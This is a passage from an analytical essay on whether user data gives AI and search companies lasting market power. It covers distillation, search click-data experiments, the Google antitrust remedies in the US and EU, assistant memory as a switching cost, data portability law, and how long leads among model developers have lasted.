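Distillation can also transfer some of what one model has learned from its users to another, without sharing the conversations. In results from Liu and colleagues, a weak model, Mistral-7B, rose from −19.0 to 56.2 on WildBench after training on GPT-4o-mini's answers to 20,000 requests. Vicuna-7B, which had already learned from ChatGPT conversations, gained only 2.7 points from the same kind of training.

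Mistral's low starting score suggests that it had little training as an assistant, so much of its gain probably came from learning how to respond to requests. Distillation is most useful for catching up on skills that another model already has. It helps much less with overtaking that model, and a rival has to repeat the process when the leader improves. Terms that forbid distillation are hard to enforce against someone who can collect ordinary answers. A lead based on user data will therefore usually last less time than it took to gather the data.

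### Which use of the data is hardest to copy

Developers may be able to use even business customers' data to choose new products. Dinneen and Vagle note that Anthropic has published a method for sorting conversations into categories of use after removing identifying details. The advantage doesn't last long, though, because once a product is on sale, rivals can see what it does and build their own without knowing how the company got the idea.

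A company can also use the data to tune the software around a model, including its standing instructions, its tools and the rules for when to make suggestions. This can matter a lot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in one set of coding tests, Cursor's software with Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Composer's low price explains some of the difference, but Cursor had also trained Composer to work with its own software.

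Outsiders can often discover how such software works, especially if part of it runs on the user's computer. Jackson and colleagues describe how the programmer Parth Thakkar did this with GitHub Copilot in 2022. He found a small statistical model that Copilot used to decide whether to show each suggestion, based on 11 pieces of information such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Rivals could copy this design, though they would need their own data to set its values well.

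Training a model's parameters on users' live responses is the hardest use of their data for a rival to copy. The method is public, and RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's approach that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. But the training works best with responses to the model's current version, so a rival needs enough people using its own model every day and can't get the same result just by buying Cursor's old records.

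A large company can buy those users, as SpaceX did, but their data may come with restrictions. Cursor's staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training (The Information, *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*). A smaller company can collect its own responses, as Cursor did. A popular product in one field may be enough to start, even if another company has many more users.

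## What web search shows about user data and market power

Search engines have learned from their users' live responses for more than two decades, so economists can measure effects in search that are still hard to measure in language models. Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. Its critics say the data from those searches helps keep rivals out. Google attributes its share to the quality of its product and argues that extra data soon stops helping.

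### What a click teaches

A single click on a search result could be an accident, so a search engine needs many clicks to determine which page people prefer. Suppose 30% of the people who type a certain query would choose page A and 20% would choose page B. After ten searches, chance could easily put B ahead. After about 200, the gap between the pages is twice the typical random error. An engine that receives the query once a week needs almost four years to collect 200 searches, while an engine with 50 times as many users needs four weeks.

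Even a small search engine soon has enough clicks to rank results well for a common query such as "weather", so a large engine's advantage should show up mainly in rare queries. Engines reduce the shortage of clicks on rare queries by pooling clicks from similar ones, but this works less well when a query is unlike any other.

### An experiment with less data

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, tested this with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz ran 5,000 queries through the same algorithm at 12 levels of user data. If ten people had clicked a page, the algorithm counted five clicks at the 50% level, one at the 10% level and none at the 1% level. Almost 600 people then rated the results for 493 of these queries, along with results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine produced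 them.

The queries came from one week of searches by Cliqz's users, grouped by popularity:

| Group of queries | Average searches per week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Least popular 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

For the three most popular groups of queries, result quality stopped rising at about 20% of Cliqz's data, and its results with all the data were about as good as Google's. For the two rarest groups, which made up 74% of searches, quality was much lower and was still rising when the algorithm had all the data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

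The experiment only removed data, so it can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google if it had Google's records. Part of the gap could come from Google's algorithm or its larger index of web pages. The 74% also depends on Cliqz's size, because a query that its users typed once a week may reach Google many times a day. On the other hand, Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets, so the experiment probably understates the harm from losing data.

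Klein and colleagues conclude that Google would have to share data for competition to increase, but that sharing alone would probably not be enough. One of them, Jens Prüfer, also co-wrote the model in which data-driven markets tip to one firm. They cite a similar experiment in China, in which a smaller search engine lost access to the market leader's search suggestions and clicks on the smaller engine's suggestions fell by 4.6%.

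### Why people use Google

Better results protect an incumbent only if users respond to them. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied this by tracking the searches of 2,354 American desktop users through a browser extension. When they asked one group to choose a search engine, only 1.2% of its Google users chose Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of Google users accepted. When the payments ended and these users had to choose again, 33% stayed with Bing. Most of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected.

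A third group received $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Two months later, those who had accepted still made 46% of their searches on Bing. Some preferred it, while others had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. So Google benefits from inattention and from people's low opinion of an alternative they have never tried. The measured cost of switching was close to zero.

To estimate the value of data, the researchers followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing. They used the share of searches in which people clicked the top result as a measure of quality, and fitted the curve

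r = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where r is that share, n is the number of past searches for the query, α is the starting level, β is the value of extra data and θ sets how quickly returns diminish. They estimated θ at about 0.95. At exactly 1 the curve becomes a logarithm, so every doubling of data brings nearly the same gain, in this case about half a percentage point. With Google's data, Bing's share of clicks on the top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

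Allcott and colleagues then simulated several policies for US desktop search. These figures include the feedback from users to data and back to quality:

| Policy or change | Google's share | Change in consumer benefit, per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | None |
| Google shares its search and click data | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome users choose an engine at installation | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
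| Users are attentive, well informed and free to switch | 75.7% | +$5.92 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |

Feedback from data increased the effect of these changes on market share by only about 1%. That corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.01 in the earlier calculation, which is very weak, since a lead keeps growing on its own only at a strength of 1 or more. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of a data feedback loop in search.

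The researchers tested how users respond to search quality by reversing the order of Bing's results for some participants. Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points, but the true effect could be between zero and about 9. Even when the researchers assumed the strongest response consistent with their results, data sharing had little effect. They call this part of the study speculative because it extrapolates from new queries to all queries. Microsoft supplied the search records, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

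### Longer histories make each search more useful

A search engine can also learn from each person's search history. If someone types "python", their past searches help indicate whether they want the programming language or the snake. Using Yahoo search records, Schäfer and Sapi (2020), in *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, found that results for a query improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had longer histories for those people.

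An early draft of the study describes about 80 million searches by 29 million users over 32 days in 2010. Among queries that started with poor results and had 10,000 searches in that period, the share of searches that ended on the top result rose by about 8 percentage points where users had long search histories and 4.8 points where they had short ones. The comparison was not randomised, so heavy users may type different kinds of queries, which could be easier to improve for other reasons. The histories were also very short, at about five searches per user in the long-history group and three in the other.

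In their later article, *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) warn that ignoring this interaction could lead to underestimating the advantage of scale. Within-user learning can make across-user learning more efficient. If two search engines had equal numbers of users, the one that knew more about each user would then improve faster.

### Where the studies disagree

The studies differ less on the value of data than their conclusions suggest. Allcott and colleagues calculate that going from 1 to 5,000 searches for a query raises the click rate on the top result by 6.1 percentage points. They put the equivalent gain in Schäfer and Sapi's article at 3–5 points. Allcott and colleagues therefore find a slightly larger return to data, even though they see little benefit in sharing it.

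The size of the smaller rival explains much of the disagreement. Bing already has 11% of US desktop searches, so gaining Google's data would double its own only about three times. The same data would double a Cliqz-sized firm's many more times, and each doubling would improve its results. Data sharing could therefore help a new search engine a lot even if it did little for the second-largest one.

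The groups also measure different outcomes. Klein and colleagues show that data improves results, but they don't show that better results would have won Cliqz any users. Allcott and colleagues find that users barely respond to modest changes in quality. If Schäfer and Sapi are right about the value of users' search histories, a rival that receives anonymised records would learn less from each search than Google does, because it couldn't link that search to the person's earlier ones.

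### United States v. Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal trial court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google was paying about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, and Mehta found that these contracts deprived rivals of the scale they needed to compete. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. In a sample of 3.7 million distinct queries from Google and Bing, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

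This shows how unequal the data is, particularly for rare queries, but not how much the missing queries would have improved Bing. Mehta also cited internal Google experiments suggesting that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. This is evidence of market power, and it also suggests that users don't respond much to search quality. If so, defaults did more to protect Google than a data feedback loop did.

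In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some data from its search index and some records of how users interact with results, but no advertising data. He also banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for Google's Gemini app. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement.

Generative AI was a major reason for this restraint. In 2024, Mehta found that generative AI had not yet greatly reduced a search engine's need for user data. A year later he wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case." AI companies had become better placed, financially and technologically, to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been for decades. Mehta wanted to keep Google from using its old contracts to dominate chatbots as well, but he was wary of interfering in a market that was changing quickly.

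Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the remedy was too mild for the offence. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. Part of this criticism is supported by the simulations by Allcott and colleagues, in which changing the default cuts Google's share far more than sharing data does. But making Bing the default would leave many people with a search engine they like less.

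Both sides have appealed. Enforcers want the appeals court to keep the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the finding overturned and argues that it won by competing on merit. The two sides jointly requested oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, so the case was still open at the start of that month (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are also arguing about compliance in the trial court, where Google complains that enforcers are demanding measures that go beyond Mehta's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

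### The EU order on search data

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to start sharing anonymised search data with some rivals by January 2027, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android to rival* (2026). Eligible rivals explicitly include chatbots that can search the web, according to Southern's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (2026). Recipients get daily records that include the searcher's region, with access for five years at prices based on cost.

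The main dispute was over privacy. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the order would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation. Google had sought to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the data, but the Commission refused (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). A rare query can identify a person, for example if it combines an unusual illness with the name of a village. But Cliqz most needed more data on rare queries, so removing them would have eliminated much of the benefit to small rivals.

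Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, describes a further complaint from DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine. Companies that license the data must pass external audits, but DuckDuckGo asks who will check Google's reported costs and filtering figures. A high price or an overly strict filter could make the data much less useful even if Google never openly refuses to share it.

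### How far the comparison extends to language models

Chatbots also receive many rare requests, but a language model can often work out an answer from what it learned in pretraining, while a search engine has to learn which page answers an unusual query. A model can write a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler even if no other user has asked for one. Much of the text that makes this possible is available to every developer, so a chatbot with few users starts in a much better position than Cliqz did. The comparison with search holds better for rare facts. If hardly any text explains an error code on an obscure machine, the model can't work out the code's meaning from general knowledge.

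The parallel with search is closer for fresh information. A model's parameters don't contain this morning's train cancellations, so the chatbot has to look them up. A search engine with many users can detect within minutes which pages people are choosing, while a small one may not get enough clicks to do so until the news is old.

Default placement carries over most directly from search to language models, because it doesn't depend on how the product works. The Commission found that rival AI agents couldn't work as well on Android phones as Google's Gemini, and its July decisions require Google to let them respond to voice commands and carry out tasks in the background. The experiment with Bing suggests that defaults matter even when switching is easy, because people who never try a rival may keep underestimating it. A default helps a developer win users, but it improves the developer's model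 only if those users' data is valuable.

Search engines and chatbots differ most clearly in the feedback they get from users. A click on a search result takes the user no extra effort and refers to one page among several. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and a user who then leaves may be satisfied, have given up, or have believed something false. Complaints and accepted code provide only some of the missing feedback. Search engines are starting to have the same problem as they answer more questions themselves. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

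### When a chatbot depends on a search engine

Chatbots now search the web for many answers, so an advantage in search can become an advantage in chatbots. Google can use its own index for Gemini, and its crawler reaches more pages than its rivals' crawlers. OpenAI has relied partly on outside search providers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that Google had turned down OpenAI's request to use its search technology. He also said ChatGPT was still years away from answering 80% of its queries with OpenAI's own search technology. Later that year, Microsoft closed its general Bing search service for developers and directed them to one built for AI agents on its own cloud platform.

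Better search results improve the text in a model's context window but don't change its parameters. They can make answers about local businesses or recent events more accurate, but do little for a mathematical proof. A model can also read 20 pages before it answers, whereas a person may look at only one or two, so it matters less whether the best page ranks first or eighth, as long as the index contains it.

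A rival can buy access to a search index, but the owner can raise the price or refuse to sell. Building an index is expensive, and a new one lacks the click data needed to rank pages well for rare queries. From January 2027, the EU order could give qualifying chatbot developers some of that data, but it covers only searches and clicks, not Google's copies of web pages.

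## Whether an assistant's memory creates switching costs or a network effect

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can keep notes about a user and use them in later conversations. People who rely on these notes have a reason to stay with one assistant. Analysts disagree about whether this creates a network effect, which would also attract new users to the largest firm, or only a switching cost.

### How the three assistants remember

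When someone asks a question, the memory software selects saved text that looks relevant and adds it to the context window, without changing the model's parameters. The model then uses that text much as if the user had just typed it.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, stored short facts and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. The facts went out of date, so ChatGPT might still recommend restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, added in April 2025, that reads past chats and writes notes on what seems useful. The 2026 version also revises these notes as time passes, for example by rewriting a planned trip as a past one.

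Claude saves separate topics during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion unless the user chooses to include them. Gemini can draw on a person's other Google accounts through Personal Intelligence, launched in January 2026. Android Authority (2026) reports that Gemini picks out the most relevant details instead of loading everything into the model.

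| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored information | Saved facts and a summary of past chats | Separate topics | Past chats and the user's instructions |
| Older chats | Used when relevant | Searchable on paid plans | Used when relevant |
| Connected sources | Files and apps such as Gmail | Tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps and YouTube |
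| Import from rivals | None mentioned in OpenAI's guide | Pasted text | Pasted text and full chat histories |

OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with a question about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT lists the kinds of parts that have to match, but with memory it can use stored details of the user's camera and housing to name the part to buy. On OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's recall of facts about users rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Better memory gives users more to lose when they switch assistants, but if rivals improve theirs too, a new assistant will also learn about them faster.

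### Stickiness or a network effect

Evans calls memory "stickiness, not a network effect", but Brcic (2025) calls it "Network Effect 2.0" in *The Memory Wars*. Brcic argues that older platforms became more valuable as more people joined, while an assistant becomes more valuable as it learns more about one person. This value could grow faster than the memory, because the assistant can combine memories to reach new insights. Leaving would then feel like a "cognitive amputation", and Brcic expects one winner to take the market.

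Brcic borrows the growth rates from two rules of thumb about networks. Under Metcalfe's law, a network's value grows with the number of possible pairs of users, and under Reed's law, it grows with the number of possible groups. Ten stored facts form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. But most of these combinations are useless, since an assistant gains little from combining, for example, a user's shoe size with their sister's birthday. Brcic offers no measurements and says researchers still have to find out how value grows with memory.

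Even very fast growth would not make memory a network effect. It is a case of what Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning, in which a person's data improves the product only for that person. Their example is a smart thermostat that learns when its owner likes the house to be warm. In the notation used earlier, a person with history h values an assistant at

r + m(h)

where r is its worth without memory and m(h) is what memory adds. The number of other users, N, doesn't appear. A new user has no history with any assistant, so m(h) is zero everywhere and the largest firm has no advantage. Someone with a long history loses m(h) by leaving, which is a switching cost. Evans therefore has the right term, though Brcic may still be right that the cost is high.

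Google is a partial exception, because a person who has used Gmail and Maps for ten years already has a long history with Google when they first open Gemini. That can be a good reason to choose Gemini, but it comes from the person's own data and would be just as strong if Gemini had few other users. Rivals can get some of this data with the user's permission, as ChatGPT does when it connects to Gmail.

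Memory alone doesn't imply the single winner that Brcic predicts. If half of all users have a history with ChatGPT and half with Gemini, both companies can keep their customers for years. In Hagiu and Wright's model one firm does win every customer, but there the same customers return in every period and all value the products the same way. The winner also earns less from within-user learning than from across-user learning. When a customer buys from the losing firm, that firm learns about the customer's needs and becomes a better alternative for them later, so the winner has to offer a lower price to keep customers from switching.

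### What leaving costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user values an assistant's memory at $8 a month and that a new assistant would rebuild it evenly over two months. After switching, the user's loss would start at $8 a month and fall steadily to zero, averaging $4 a month, so switching would cost $8 in total. If the new assistant is worth $3 a month more to the user in other ways, the user recovers that cost in 8/3, or about 2.7, months.

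An import tool reduces this cost more than proportionally. If the user can carry over a share q of the memory's value, the cost of leaving is

8 × (1 − q)²

because the initial loss is smaller and the new assistant also has less to rebuild. With half the value carried over, leaving costs $2 and the move pays for itself in about two weeks. With three quarters, the user initially loses $2 a month and gains $3, so they are better off from the first day.

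Rebuilding time matters as much as the value of the memory. If rebuilding took two years instead of two months, leaving without importing the memory would cost $96, and the better assistant would need 32 months to make up for it. A long rebuilding time would support Brcic's warning about lock-in. Brcic suggests measuring how long a person takes to reach the same performance on a new platform. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice a week probably has little to rebuild.

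Leaving a messaging app is different. Suppose a person has 20 contacts on an app, each worth 40 cents a month, which again makes $8 a month. A rival app is better by $3 a month, but none of the contacts use it. Someone who moves alone loses $5 a month, and using the new app for longer doesn't reduce that loss. If all 21 people moved together, each would gain $3 a month. Exporting a contact list doesn't help, because the contacts are still on the old app.

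### How quickly a rival can learn a user's tastes

An assistant learns, among other things, what kind of answer a user likes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated these tastes from 115,396 comparisons on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy mattered most, but people differed widely over style. For example, the average user slightly preferred an answer with a table, while 42% preferred the same answer without one.

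The researchers then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from these estimates. For each of 4,916 prompts, a router picked one of ten models' answers. They compared its choice with the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average value to users in their sample. If the chosen answer is worth d more to a user, the model predicts that the user will prefer it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

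so d = 0 gives 50% and d = 1 gives 73%. Averaging over users and prompts gives a predicted win rate.

| Method | Predicted win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Router that knows only the prompt | 54% |
| Router that knows the prompt and has seen 40 of the user's choices | 60% |
| Router that knows the prompt and the user's tastes exactly | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a written statement of the user's tastes | 68% |

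Ten choices closed 29% of the simulated router's gap in benefit between knowing only the prompt and knowing the user's tastes exactly, and 40 choices closed 58%. The first ten choices helped as much as the next 30, so returns diminished, whereas Brcic expects value to accelerate as memory deepens.

The written statement contained at most four plain instructions, such as a preference for concise answers. It did about as well as the fully informed router on the 100 test prompts. Which of the two ranks higher depends on links, which accounted for 42% of the benefit from the instructions. If users didn't value links, the statement would win 61% of the time and the router 64%. In this calculation, an answer also gets credit for including a link even if the link doesn't work.

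A user can copy four instructions into another assistant in a minute, so taste alone should hardly keep anyone from switching providers. Written instructions also take less computation than the router, which needs ten answers to every question before it can choose one. A router that had to pick a model in advance, using the prompt and 40 past choices, had a win rate of only 54%.

These results come from simulated users whose tastes never change. Fradkin and colleagues couldn't follow the same people long enough to check whether real tastes are that stable. The study also measures only users' taste in responses. Forty choices between answers would not reveal facts such as which camera a user owns or which client is late paying. If such facts account for most of a memory's value, a rival will take longer to catch up unless the user can transfer them.

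The study also gives users a reason to use several assistants. Even if each person had to stick with one model, the best choice for 53% of them would differ from the best choice for the average user. An independent router that knew a person's tastes could send each request to a suitable model, so the person would not need to settle on one developer. But the router's owner could gain the power the developers lost and could, for example, favour models that paid it fees.

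### Moving a memory to another assistant

Claude and Gemini both let users import memories from a rival assistant. The user copies a ready-made prompt into the old assistant, which writes out what it has stored about them, and then pastes the reply into the new one. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes importing as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Users leaving Claude can ask it to write out its memories word for word.

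Google added its import tool on 26 March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026). It also accepts complete chat histories from ChatGPT and Claude, in files of up to 5 gigabytes. A full history is more useful than a list of memories because a new assistant can make its own notes from it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the memory summary shown to users can omit details, and that ChatGPT finds some of what it needs by searching old chats. Differences in file format are no longer much of an obstacle, because language models can translate between formats without custom software, as Marro and Torr point out.

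Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* states that Google may train its models on imported chats. Someone who switches from ChatGPT can therefore give Google a record of how they reacted to OpenAI's answers, which Google could not otherwise see. If enough people did this, the import tool would weaken OpenAI's exclusive access to its usage data, in addition to making it easier for users to leave.

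Like network effects, switching costs give large firms a reason to resist compatibility, and AI companies have partly behaved as this predicts. Two challengers built import tools, while OpenAI's guide to memory mentioned none as of October 2026. However, OpenAI lets users download their chats, and Google's upload tool relies on those downloads.

### What portability law requires

Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", and to pass it to another company. Since September 2025, a separate law, the Data Act, has extended portability to data from connected devices (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*).

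The GDPR right may not cover everything in an assistant's memory. In 2017, European data protection authorities issued guidance saying that the right covers records of a person's activity but not conclusions a company draws from them. It would therefore cover a chat about restaurants, but might not cover the assistant's inference that the user "dislikes noisy places". The law also doesn't require the new provider to accept the data. As of April 2026, Google's import tool wasn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so many of the people with the clearest legal right to move their chats couldn't use it.

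Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Portability Revisited* that current portability rules mainly serve the companies that hold the data. They want people to keep their data in their own secure store and let applications work from it. Brcic similarly proposes mandatory portability first and user-owned memory later. If every assistant read from the same personal store, switching would take very little effort, and people could use several assistants without teaching each one the same facts.

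Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with 15 people, who downloaded their own records from Amazon, Google and other companies. An AI agent then tried to pick out each person's future Amazon purchases from a list that also contained 40 similar products. With Amazon data alone, its top five choices included at least one real purchase 86.6% of the time. Adding Google data raised this only slightly, to 90.0%. Shopping records are not chatbot memories, but the test shows that ordinary data exports can already be useful to an outside assistant.

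The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms to get a user's consent before combining personal data from different core services. This weakens Google's head start to the extent that people refuse. Google makes Personal Intelligence optional and lets users choose which apps to connect.

### How many people have switched

Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* reports that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep its memory of them and their chat history. That is plausible, but there is little evidence about people who have left a chatbot.

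The clearest episode of switching came at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US Department of Defense after Anthropic had refused the department's terms. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% from 27 to 28 February, while downloads of Claude's app rose 51%. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* lists the deal and Claude's coding ability among the reasons people might move. Anthropic extended Claude's memory to free users in March, according to Syracuse University.

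Memory didn't stop everyone from leaving, but these figures show changes over a single day, not how many people left for good. If 1 user in 10,000 normally deleted the app each day, a 295% increase would raise that to about 4 in 10,000. Some people who deleted it may have kept their accounts or used both assistants. Those who left most readily may also have had the least stored in ChatGPT, so the episode is weak evidence about people who had relied on its memory for years.

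Google's staggered release of its import tool offers a better test. Researchers could compare how many ChatGPT users took up Gemini in the United States and in Europe, before and after the tool appeared in March 2026. A larger rise in the United States would suggest that people had stayed with ChatGPT to keep their memories. Brcic proposes comparing how long users stay with and without memory, but that comparison would mislead if the people who turn memory on are already the most enthusiastic users. A developer could avoid this problem by giving the feature to randomly chosen users first.

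### Prices and entry when leaving is costly

Free assistants fit the bargain stage of Farrell and Klemperer's "bargain-then-ripoff" pattern. The ripoff could be higher subscription prices, tighter usage limits or more advertising.

The switching cost limits how much extra a company can charge. In the example above, leaving costs $8, so a user who plans to keep using an assistant for two years would gain by moving to an equally good rival if their present provider charged more than about 33 cents a month extra. With the slower rebuilding time, leaving costs $96, so the provider could charge up to $4 a month extra. Many people don't make such calculations, as the experiment with Bing showed, so a company may be able to charge inattentive users more.

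Competition for new customers can offset some of these later charges. Farrell and Klemperer write that it can be fiercer than competition without switching costs, because firms are bidding for years of future profit. But they think switching costs more often weaken competition overall. Firms become less willing to go after each other's existing customers, which also discourages large-scale entry.

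A well-funded newcomer could still afford the costs in the first version of the example. Compensating 10 million people at $8 each would take $80 million, or 4% of the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised in 2025. The newcomer would also need a product at least as good and would have to persuade people to try it. But each customer could accept the offer without waiting for anyone else. People who have never used an assistant wouldn't need compensation.

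Portability rules reduce what a newcomer has to pay, but they may also make companies less generous to new users. Hagiu and Wright warn that when a law forces an incumbent to share its data, rivals may compete less hard for customers because they expect to receive the data anyway. This concern applies less to memory, which reaches a rival only if the customer asks for the transfer. A company would still have less reason to subsidise new users if they could easily take their history elsewhere.

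### When memory would become a network effect

An assistant's memory of one user can benefit others if the developer trains its shared model on it. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. Memory is then another input to across-user learning, the data feedback loop that Morningstar describes. Its value for this purpose is uncertain. A model learns almost nothing about the next user from the fact that one user is vegetarian, but training on a record of how people corrected its travel plans might help it plan better for everyone.

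A memory shared by a team would create a more direct network effect. If ten colleagues use one assistant, and what each of them teaches it is worth $1 a month to every other member, each person gets $9 a month in value from the others' contributions. Someone who switches assistants alone loses all of that value, just as they would lose their contacts by leaving a messaging app, and a new colleague has a good reason to choose the assistant the team already uses.

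This effect depends on the size of the team, not on the provider's total number of users. A team of ten gets the same benefit from a provider with a thousand customers as from one with a billion, and a manager can move the whole team at once. The effect would favour the largest provider only if many organisations shared memories with their clients and suppliers. Claude's standard memory currently keeps separate memories for each member of an organisation, and even the organisation's owners can't read them.

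Private memory can also strengthen a network effect that has another source, such as training on users' chats. Suppose two free assistants are equally good today, and each will improve by training on its users' chats. If neither had memory, a new user could pick either one and switch next year to whichever had improved more. Memory makes switching harder, so it makes sense to start with the assistant that will improve more, which is the one most other people will choose. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this in search, even though trying Bing is free.

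The effect can be strong only if user data improves the shared model a lot, and experiments on user feedback have mostly found modest gains. It also requires new users to consider how each assistant will learn from other people. Hagiu and Wright expect most consumers to compare only what the products offer today. If they do, an assistant's existing popularity gives them no extra reason to choose it.

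## Whether leads among model developers have lasted

If advantages in data or users compounded, the leading developer should have pulled further ahead with each generation of models. Nearly four years of test scores and almost three years of sales records are available, which is enough to check whether any developer has done so.

### Gaps in capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows how many ECI points each developer's best model was behind the leader's.

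| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leader | Leader | Leader | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 5.1 | 8.4 | 5.1 | Leader |
| Google | 9.3 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| Meta | 12.6 | 13.7 | 22.0 | 8.2 |
| xAI | No score | 11.9 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek | 30.6 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Best open-weight model | 8.2 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 5.2 |

The top scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, so small differences mean little. But the leader's margin over the next developer in the table fell from 7.5 points at the end of 2024 to 0.8 in August 2026, and the leader changed.

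The top scores have stayed close since then. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the lead since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also names these two models as the index's leaders.

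Scores from different dates are hard to compare. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model a score of 166, three points lower than Mantell and Stewart did. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists a change of method on 4 November. The gap between two models scored at the same time is more reliable than the change in one model's score between months.

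### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder reports that the top model changed 17 times after February 2024, and that the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

Companies held the lead for longer than the individual models in these figures. In eight of the 17 changes of top model, OpenAI replaced its own model. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI had the top model from 12 September 2024 until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June 2026, except for 39 days when Google led.

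OpenAI also had the most chatbot users in those 21 months, which may have helped its models stay ahead. But its models' lead shrank over that period. If the advantage from user data had been compounding faster than rivals could catch up, the lead should have grown.

### The distance to open-weight models

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how quickly a capability spreads beyond the companies that first reached it. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted the days since a closed model first reached each open model's score.

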